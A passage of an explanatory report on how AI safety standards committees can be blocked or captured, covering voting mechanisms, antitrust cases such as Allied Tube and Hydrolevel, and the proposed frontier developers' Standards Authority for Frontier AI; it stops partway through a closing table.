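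The developer would block all four rules if it had unlimited vetoes, but with only one it has to let three pass, and bluffing over a $5 million rule could leave it unable to stop an $18 million one. But a developer with an unused veto will block the last rule even if it costs only $1 million. Three developers that dislike the same rules can also coordinate their vetoes to block three of the four. Anyone who controls the agenda could also propose a few terrible rules early to make opponents use up their vetoes.

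### Votes and decisions with a price

Quadratic voting lets members buy votes, with money or a fixed allowance of credits, at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs one credit, and two cost four. A member with 100 credits can buy ten votes on one rule or five on each of four rules.

Charging the square of the number of votes leads members to buy votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose winning is worth v to a member and each extra vote has a probability p of changing the result. Buying x votes brings an expected gain of pvx and costs x², so the member does best by buying pv/2 votes. A member with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many, if p is the same for both. If p is the same for everyone, the side with more at stake in total should win, but in a committee of nine, p may differ a lot from member to member.

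*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) compares the two methods on four California ballot propositions, using 10,000 simulated sets of elections for each sample of voters. Both methods gave higher expected welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting did better on average and gave minorities more victories, but it also produced more victories in which the minority had less at stake than the majority.

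Quadratic pricing favors anyone who can pose as several people. A company that buys 20 votes in its own name spends 400 credits. If it sends 20 consultants who buy one vote each, it spends only 20 in total. Qualcomm's alleged bloc in IEEE 802.20 would have been even more attractive under this system than under ordinary voting.

Under a system of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, each member states what a proposal is worth to it, and the committee adopts the proposal if the sum of the stated values is positive. A member whose statement changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others.

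Suppose a testing rule would cost developers A and B $8 million each and benefit C, a bank that uses their models, by $20 million. The net benefit is $4 million, so the rule passes. Without C it would have failed, so C pays $16 million, the amount the rule costs A and B, and still gains $4 million. If A exaggerates its cost to $13 million, the rule fails, but A has to pay $12 million, the net benefit that B and C lose. A would save only $8 million, so it does better by reporting its true cost.

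But A and B can manipulate the system together. If each claims a cost of $100 million, the rule fails by such a wide margin that it would have failed even if one of them had said nothing. Neither changed the result alone, so neither pays. The committee also cannot give C's $16 million to A and B as compensation, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate their costs to receive more.

The committee could probably detect such a crude lie, since $200 million is a lot to lose on one testing rule. But if the committee has to judge whether stated costs are plausible, it is again assessing objections one by one, which the payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

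### Unanimity and private information

Members who all want the same thing may also vote against what they know. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous jury can increase the risk of convicting an innocent person, because jurors consider when their votes would change the verdict.

Their reasoning also applies to a committee that has to decide whether a proposed safety test works. Suppose half of all proposed tests work, and each of three members tries the test privately, with a 70% chance of getting the right answer. They consider approving a test that doesn't work and rejecting one that does equally bad, and they don't discuss their results. Approval requires all three votes.

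A member whose trial went badly can change the outcome only if the other two vote yes. If they vote honestly, both of their trials must have gone well. With two good trials and one bad one, the test has a 70% chance of working, so she should vote yes despite her own trial. But once members reason this way, a yes vote is weaker evidence of a good trial. In the symmetric equilibrium, a member with a bad trial votes yes about 31% of the time. With nine members, this rises to 77%.

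| Members | Rule | Voting | Bad test approved | Good test rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | Honest | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | Unanimity | Honest | 3% | 66% |
| 3 | Unanimity | Strategic | 14% | 50% |
| 9 | Majority | Honest | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | Unanimity | Honest | Less than 0.1% | 96% |
| 9 | Unanimity | Strategic | 20% | 48% |

Majority rule gives honest members no reason to change their votes in this example. With nine members, both kinds of mistake are less likely under majority rule than under unanimity with strategic voting.

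Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six and found that, under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the theory was less accurate about the groups' decisions than about individual votes.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) reaches the opposite conclusion by adding either a possible mistrial or limited communication between jurors. Under fairly general conditions, jurors can then vote honestly in equilibrium, and unanimity performs better than any other rule. Both additions suit a standards committee, whose members talk to one another and can send a draft back for another round. But talking may not fully solve the problem. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports Feddersen as saying that unanimity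 doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people thought.

Jurors in these models want the right verdict, but a developer that has found a flaw in a safety test may prefer to keep the flaw secret, because a weak test is easier to pass. It would then withhold its evidence from the committee under either majority rule or unanimity. An independent trial of the test would be more useful than a different voting threshold.

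### Voting with the market in mind

A company that votes for a bad standard may have to sell products based on it. Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, argues that this can lead members to choose the best standard without any special voting rule. In Spulber's model, suppliers, producers, distributors and inventors first vote on a standard and then trade with one another. A large group has more votes than a small one, but its members compete so hard that they have little power over prices, which lets the small group take more of the profit.

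Suppose a standard makes production cheaper but parts more expensive to make. Producers and suppliers won't necessarily vote on opposite sides, because prices adjust after the vote and each group's profit depends on the total value the standard creates, not just on the group's own costs. Every group votes for the most valuable standard if its members agree about the effects of each one, and a majority of each group still does if they disagree.

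Patents can upset this result when only inventors vote. In an example with seven inventors, the better standard earns 110 in royalties and the worse one earns 100. Three inventors hold patents needed only for the better standard, two only for the worse one, and two for both. Five inventors would share the 110 and get 22 each, while four would share the 100 and get 25 each. The two whose patents are needed for both therefore prefer the worse standard, and it wins by four votes to three. Spulber's solution is to require five of the seven votes, so that the four can't pass the worse standard alone.

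The model assumes that members don't vote in blocs, although bloc voting has caused trouble in real committees. It also assumes that a member who is indifferent between two standards votes for the better one. In practice, a small favour from a company might change that member's vote. Spulber acknowledges research funding from Qualcomm, among others. Qualcomm had an interest in the policy debate about patents in standards, though this doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

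The biggest problem for AI safety is that Spulber's definition of the best standard counts the industry's profits and the benefits to its customers, but not harm to anyone else. On this basis, Spulber suggests that consumer representatives don't need to take part. That may be reasonable for a memory card, because buyers will refuse one that doesn't work, but it is much less reasonable for an AI model that helps a customer attack someone else's computers, because neither the seller nor the buyer suffers the damage.

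### What members' stakes leave out

Suppose the testing rule costs developers $16 million, saves their customers $10 million and prevents $50 million of damage to people outside the committee. The rule is worth $44 million overall, but if only developers and customers take part, their stakes add up to minus $6 million. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would then reject the rule even if every member told the truth. Quadratic voting with money would also reject it if votes matched stakes. Both methods measure what members would pay to get their way, which reflects their commercial stakes rather than public safety.

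Adding a charity to represent the public wouldn't necessarily help. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, it would have to pay $6 million to change the result, several times what the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC each year for all its standards work. A public agency might be able to pay, but it would first have to estimate the damage, and the developers would dispute its figure.

Giving each member an equal allowance of votes or credits would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would measure only which decisions matter most to each member. A developer would use its allowance against the rule that costs it most, which might well be the one that protects the public most.

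The median has a similar weakness, because it reflects only the members' preferences. A public authority could correct this by setting a minimum. If the minimum were 40 days and the committee's median were 30, the result would be 40, and members would still gain nothing by lying because the minimum wouldn't depend on their answers. The authority would need its own evidence about risk, and developers would have a reason to lobby it for a lower minimum.

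Standards bodies don't normally use these methods. In ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and The Open Group, members can't save votes for a decision that matters more to them. Spulber observes that standards bodies generally decide through votes and discussion, without payments beforehand. In 2006 Casella and colleagues knew of no institution that had used storable votes in their pure form. The most similar method in common use was cumulative voting, in which voters can give several votes to one candidate. Companies often use it to elect their boards, and Illinois used it to elect the lower house of its legislature until 1980.

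Consortia that sell board seats with their most expensive memberships let companies buy influence. But a company pays the same annual fee whether a testing rule would cost it $1 million or $20 million, so the fee is a poor measure of how much the company cares about any one decision.

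## When does competition law forbid blocking or capture?

A company can follow every rule of a standards body and still break competition law (called antitrust law in the US), which covers what members do inside a committee. The law also lets a company claim compensation if it loses business because its rivals rigged a standard.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most standards under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A standard's benefits can be large. For example, if five AI developers agree on one method for measuring error rates, buyers can compare their models, and a new company knows which test it has to pass.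 But if the developers choose a method that works only on their own models, the standard keeps competitors out.

### Packing a meeting: Allied Tube

Electricians run wires through buildings in tubing called conduit, and in 1980 almost all the conduit sold in the United States was steel. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, wanted the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to approve plastic conduit in the next edition of the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities write into their building laws. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

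Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) reports that they recruited 230 new members to vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow it.

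The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. A jury nevertheless found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and set damages at $3.8 million.

The trial judge threw out the verdict. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, US competition law doesn't apply to people who try to persuade a government to pass a law, even if the law would hurt their competitors. The judge thought NFPA was much like a legislature because so many governments copied the code. *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC filed on appeal in 1986, argued that NFPA was a private organisation and that lobbying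 it was not the same as lobbying a government. Allied had itself argued in another case that the doctrine did not protect NFPA. The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1988.

The Supreme Court decided only whether Allied was immune. Contreras describes the Court's warning against "stacking" a standards body as dicta, meaning a comment that the decision didn't depend on. The Court also limited its ruling to the code's own effect on the market, excluding the effect of laws that copied it.

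This limit could matter for AI if developers packed a US committee to weaken a testing standard and a state then made the weak version compulsory. A testing company could seek damages for customers it lost because they followed the standard voluntarily, but it would have a much harder time claiming for those it lost because of the state's law.

### Using a committee's name: Hydrolevel

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a letter and two committee officers at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which wrote a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel introduced one with a short time delay, so that ripples in the water wouldn't shut off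 the boiler. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer.

John James, an M&M vice president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer.

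ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as they normally would. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that a time delay left no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. In fact, a manufacturer could allow for the delay by mounting the device higher. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

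By the time Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction in 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. The main committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of Hardin's letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers continued to resist the product. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974 and cleared its officials. James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

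M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000, leaving ASME as the only defendant. The trial court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, an amount the appeals court found excessive. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable even though it had gained nothing from the scheme. Its officers had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for ASME.

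The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that if it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its officers' actions. The dissenting judges thought it unfair to impose potentially crippling damages on a non-profit body for one fraudulent answer, when it received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. But ASME found a fairly simple safeguard in publishing its written interpretations, and in a few cases the review for publication revealed technical errors.

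### Conduct, process and market effect

In both cases the courts examined what members did, whether it distorted the body's process and how it affected the market. Allied paid people to vote without considering the arguments, and the vote kept a rival product out of the code. Hardin and James bypassed their own subcommittee, and Hydrolevel lost business.

A financial interest in the outcome is not itself unlawful. Allied stood to lose sales to plastic conduit whether or not it packed the meeting. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that it would generally have been lawful for Allied to give NFPA accurate information about safety problems with the plastic. In *Hydrolevel*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation of the code that health or safety considerations reasonably supported.

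Under this test, a court considering the hypothetical 30-day rule could avoid much of the argument about motives. A developer can tell the committee that the rule would cost it $5 million per model. It can also warn that outside access makes theft too likely, even if the developer cares more about its launch date, as long as the warning is accurate. But it would take a serious legal risk if it joined other developers in paying 50 people to vote as instructed.

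A court can also demand internal documents about motives. In *Hydrolevel*, the evidence included a 1973 memo in which an M&M executive recommended keeping James. The executive praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of M&M's products, called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping M&M win more than 70% of the market. The memo is unusually direct evidence that a company wanted to capture a committee, but it wouldn't prove a violation on its own, because a company can also plan to influence a code by making good arguments.

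Competition law protects competition rather than public safety, however, and this leaves a large gap. If five developers persuade a committee to drop the 30-day rule, the public may face more risk, but no rival has necessarily lost anything. An outside testing company might have a claim if it lost business. Section 1 also requires an agreement, and a developer that packs a meeting with its own employees, acting on its own, may not have made one. A claim against that developer would have to rely on the law against monopolies, which requires proof of much greater market power.

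### Why many claims fail

Later plaintiffs often lacked direct evidence that anyone had manipulated the standards process. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected a manufacturer's claim against the American Petroleum Institute, which had been slow to certify the company's new kind of rod for oil pumps. Buyers could still choose the rod without the institute's approval, and the manufacturer hadn't shown that anyone had agreed to boycott it. A committee's delay is therefore hard to challenge if customers can buy the product without waiting for a decision.

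After the mobile standards body 3GPP removed Golden Bridge Technology's technology from a standard, the company alleged that Motorola and others had conspired to bring this about. The companies had communicated about the removal, but in 2008 an appeals court found that this evidence didn't rule out independent decisions. Members of a standards body are supposed to talk to each other, so showing that they did is weak evidence of an agreement to exclude a technology.

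Sessions Tank Liners, which relined underground tanks, lost its lawsuit because of the limit in *Allied Tube*. A competitor had persuaded an association of fire chiefs to change a model fire code in a way that hurt Sessions' business. In 1994 an appeals court held the competitor immune because Sessions' losses came from local governments enforcing the code. A company that weakens a standard may therefore be safer from a lawsuit if governments make the standard compulsory, even though that is when a weak standard does the most harm.

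The plaintiffs in these cases couldn't prove a violation, but that doesn't mean the companies behaved well. Someone has to pay for years of litigation before any damages are awarded. A successful plaintiff normally receives three times its losses, which makes suing more attractive, but a charity that wanted a stronger safety rule usually has no lost sales to recover.

### Which standards bodies does the 2004 Act protect?

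Congress reduced the legal risk for standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. A body that notifies the authorities of its activities also pays only the plaintiff's actual losses, not triple. The Act partly addresses the dissent's concern in *Hydrolevel*. It doesn't protect companies that take part in standards work, so it would have helped ASME but not M&M.

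To qualify, a body's procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act doesn't define balance, although its preamble refers to preventing any single group from dominating. Contreras reads this as a ban on domination, not a requirement that every interest category have a quota of seats. In his view, *Allied Tube* requires even less, because it forbids members from deliberately unbalancing a committee but doesn't require the body to recruit members to balance it.

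A 2018 lawsuit raised the question of which bodies qualify. NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) and several of its members. It alleged that they had written standards that disadvantaged some testers, then refused to deal with testers who didn't follow them. Symantec, an AMTSO member, argued that the 2004 Act ruled out per se liability.

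The Department of Justice intervened in June 2019. It noted that, according to NSS's complaint, AMTSO's members were mainly cybersecurity companies and only a few provided testing services. It argued that AMTSO might therefore lack the balance the Act requires, and that the court should examine the facts before dismissing the per se claims. It didn't argue that AMTSO had broken the law. The case ended without a trial, so it remained unclear how much balance the Act requires. An AI consortium could face the same argument if most of its members were developers and it wrote rules for those developers' outside testers.

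The dispute over the IEEE's 2015 patent policy raised a different question about balance. The policy changed what companies could charge for patents that others must use to follow a standard, and when they could ask a court to stop others from using those patents. Companies that earned much of their revenue from licences complained that the drafting committee didn't adequately represent them.

The answer depends partly on how one classifies companies. If "producers" includes both a chip designer that depends on licence fees and a phone maker that pays them, a committee can look balanced while one side of the patent dispute has hardly any seats. Contreras also points out that standards bodies often have separate procedures for technical standards and for their own policies, and that most of the law about balance concerns technical standards.

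Before the IEEE adopted the policy, the Department of Justice reviewed it and issued a favourable letter. In 2020, under different leadership, the Department published a supplement warning people not to treat that letter as an endorsement. The IEEE revised the policy again in 2022. A company that relies on an official letter therefore risks a change in the officials or their views.

### The European guidelines

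The European Commission gives companies more detailed advice in its 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (agreements between competitors), which explain how it applies the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. A standard will normally comply if affected competitors can take part, the procedure is transparent, no one has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The body should also allocate votes by objective and non-discriminatory rules. If a body fails one of these conditions, the Commission looks at the standard's actual effects before deciding whether it is illegal.

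The guidelines leave some room for small drafting groups. For example, three developers could start drafting a testing standard on their own to make faster progress, if other competitors can join at the important stages. They would find it much harder to defend a group that stayed closed until the text was final.

A technical agreement can harm competition even if it doesn't keep anyone out. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on technical questions about the liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. But they also agreed on the size of the tanks for it and let one another know that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. By the same logic, developers could agree that everyone should give testers at least 30 days, but it would be much riskier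 to agree that no one should give them more than that.

### Antitrust relief for AI safety

US companies had general guidelines on collaborating with competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew them without a replacement. In 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into what new guidance should contain. By then, AI developers had begun to discuss how far they could cooperate on safety.

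On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for what he called a "narrow" waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

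The two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI's talks as apparently about safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow or stop development. Two developers can share details of an attempted theft and still compete as before, but if they agree to hold back their next models for three months, customers wait longer for a better product and neither developer has to worry about the other launching first.

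In 2014 the agencies announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that policy as a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

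Officials mostly responded with scepticism. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who headed the Department of Justice's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern. Mondaq noted reports that the Department was considering updated guidance.

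Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This exemption would be much narrower than permission to agree on a pace.

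### Deterring safety or sheltering exclusion

Supporters of relief fear that companies will avoid even lawful cooperation because they don't know where the limits are. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) made this argument for a proposed bill a month before Amodei's request. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. Filing a lawsuit doesn't prove that there was an agreement, but it gives companies another reason to worry, because defending one is expensive even if they win.

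Opponents fear that an exemption would let the largest developers exclude smaller ones in the name of safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found this concern among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Gomez has an interest too, because he competes with the companies that would benefit. But *Hydrolevel* shows that the danger is real, since M&M also attacked its competitor's product on safety grounds.

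For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Chamber didn't publish a count of the answers.

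One of the experts preferred guidance because relying on existing principles alone could invite agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert thought a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, might rule out that weighing. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court rejected this defence. Frontier developers that agreed to delay their models would have a similar problem if their only defence was that competition itself makes AI unsafe. A common test that helps buyers choose safer models would be easier to defend, because it can improve competition.

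Guidance would also give companies only limited protection, because the agencies can withdraw it, as they did in 2024, and it doesn't stop consumers or competitors from suing. Congress could instead extend the approach of the 2004 Act to defined kinds of safety cooperation. Courts would then apply the rule of reason and limit damages to actual losses. Companies would owe less for an honest mistake, but a company that used a safety agreement to shut out a rival would still have to pay for the harm.

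## Could the frontier developers' planned standards authority be blocked or captured?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write shared safety rules for the most capable models. It would be a consortium, because its founders would choose how it works. They haven't settled some of the questions that matter most for blocking and capture, including who can join and what happens to a company that disobeys.

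### What the companies have said publicly

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards authority in an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a US body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before release in the US. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

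The wording "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release could claim to have complied.

The essay also promises less about the board than Hassabis did in an interview. It would give seats to independent experts and open-source representatives, but doesn't say how many. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis envisaged an independent majority, with industry and government also represented.

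OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already told reporters that the company was discussing possible standards with outside organisations and would have more to share "in the next months", according to a CNN story published by Scripps News.

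### What anonymous sources have said

The authority's name, launch date and proposed tasks come from The Information's unnamed sources. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks on 13 September. Eleven days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no confirmed launch by early December.

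*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the second article, describes the plan in more detail. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.

A working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).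 The group hadn't contacted all the candidates, so being considered doesn't mean that a person had agreed to take part.

The group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. Membership was also undecided. The sources expected the first round of testing to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the rules could later cover their models if those became capable enough. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

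### The dispute over its founding

The three companies at first wanted the government involved. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would check models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering having it answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

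The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 attributes it to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since the two men's opposition may have led officials to withhold their support. Politico had also reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea in a phone call. 李 writes that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

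Unlike members who block a ballot, Zuckerberg and Huang had no vote, and companies may lawfully lobby a president. But their reported opposition may have helped produce an authority with no government supervisor, which is easier for its founders to control than the one Hassabis proposed.

Both sides have given reasons for their positions, and both have commercial interests at stake. Hassabis argues that competition is driving AI forward faster than researchers can understand it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have a business reason to want predictable rules. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Shared tests could prevent a repeat, and the three companies can probably afford them more easily than smaller rivals.

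The frontier developers disagree on some points. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies had reached no consensus on what the standards should be.

Huang called recent predictions of disaster irresponsible and said they were "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Zuckerberg has questioned the need for new AI rules, but the reports of his call to Trump don't include his arguments against this one. Meta develops its own models, which would be tested if they exceeded the threshold.

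Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules and says the dispute is over "who writes them". *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants the solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. He also sees Amodei's request for antitrust relief as a warning sign.

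Cohere would gain if customers turned away from the American companies. In June, Gomez warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia is also among Cohere's backers, according to Fortune (2025). None of this shows that Gomez is insincere, and his question about who writes the rules is a good one regardless of who asks it.

Other companies supported Hassabis's original plan, including Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it (Fortune, 2026). But Nadella endorsed a body with federal oversight, so that support doesn't necessarily extend to the current plan.

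### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for US brokers. It also licenses people who work in the industry, monitors the markets for manipulation and collects fees from its members, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

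Developers could win or block votes even if independent members held a majority on the new authority's board. Suppose the board has eight independent members and seven from developers. Under a simple majority, the developers need only one independent member to vote with them to pass a rule. If the board instead requires 75% for important decisions, passing a rule takes 12 votes, so any four developer members can block it.

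Independent members may also lose their independence after they join. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public representatives acquire conflicts of interest that move the board away from public priorities. An AI researcher with no ties to industry could join the new board and accept a grant from a developer a year later, and the board would still count that researcher among its eight independent members. The problem is plausible, but its size is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues don't estimate how often it happens at FINRA or say whether it has changed any decisions.

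In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. If that is true of self-regulators with a government supervisor, it applies even more strongly to one that has none.

FINRA's legal position matters at least as much as its board. US securities law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker can't escape a fine by resigning and carrying on as before. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a broker can ask the SEC to review a disciplinary decision.

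The planned authority would have none of these safeguards unless a later law supplied them. If a founder's model failed a test a week before launch, the founder could release it anyway, and the authority could do little except publish the result or expel the company. The founder might also persuade the other members to relax the test by threatening to leave. If the founders wrote a rule that hurt a smaller developer, no outside official would have to approve it first, and the developer could only appeal to the authority itself or go to court.

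The authority would also depend on developers for access to their models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester that publishes an unwelcome result might not get access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally.

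State law will provide a partial substitute. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Even if the authority gave its members two weeks to report incidents, those covered by the New York law would still have to report critical ones within 72 hours. Congress might also act, since the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could increase pressure for AI rules. Founders that expect a stricter law have less reason to weaken the authority's voluntary standards.

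The best argument for the authority, even without a supervisor, is that public testers often can't see unreleased models. New York's new testing programme, for example, can study only what companies disclose. If the founders gave the authority early access, it could find a dangerous fault before the public was exposed.

### Four decisions that could be abused

The founders' charter will show how serious the risks of blocking and capture are. The table identifies which companies are likely to block or capture the authority based on what each would gain, not on anything it has done.

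| Decision | Likely blocker | Likely captor | Rule to look for in the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a frontier developer | A developer near the threshold that wants to avoid testing | The founders | A published formula, applied by people with no stake in the result |
| Where the test thresholds sit | The developer whose next model is most likely to fail | The founders, if they help write the tests | Limits fixed before testing, with a strict default if members can't agree |
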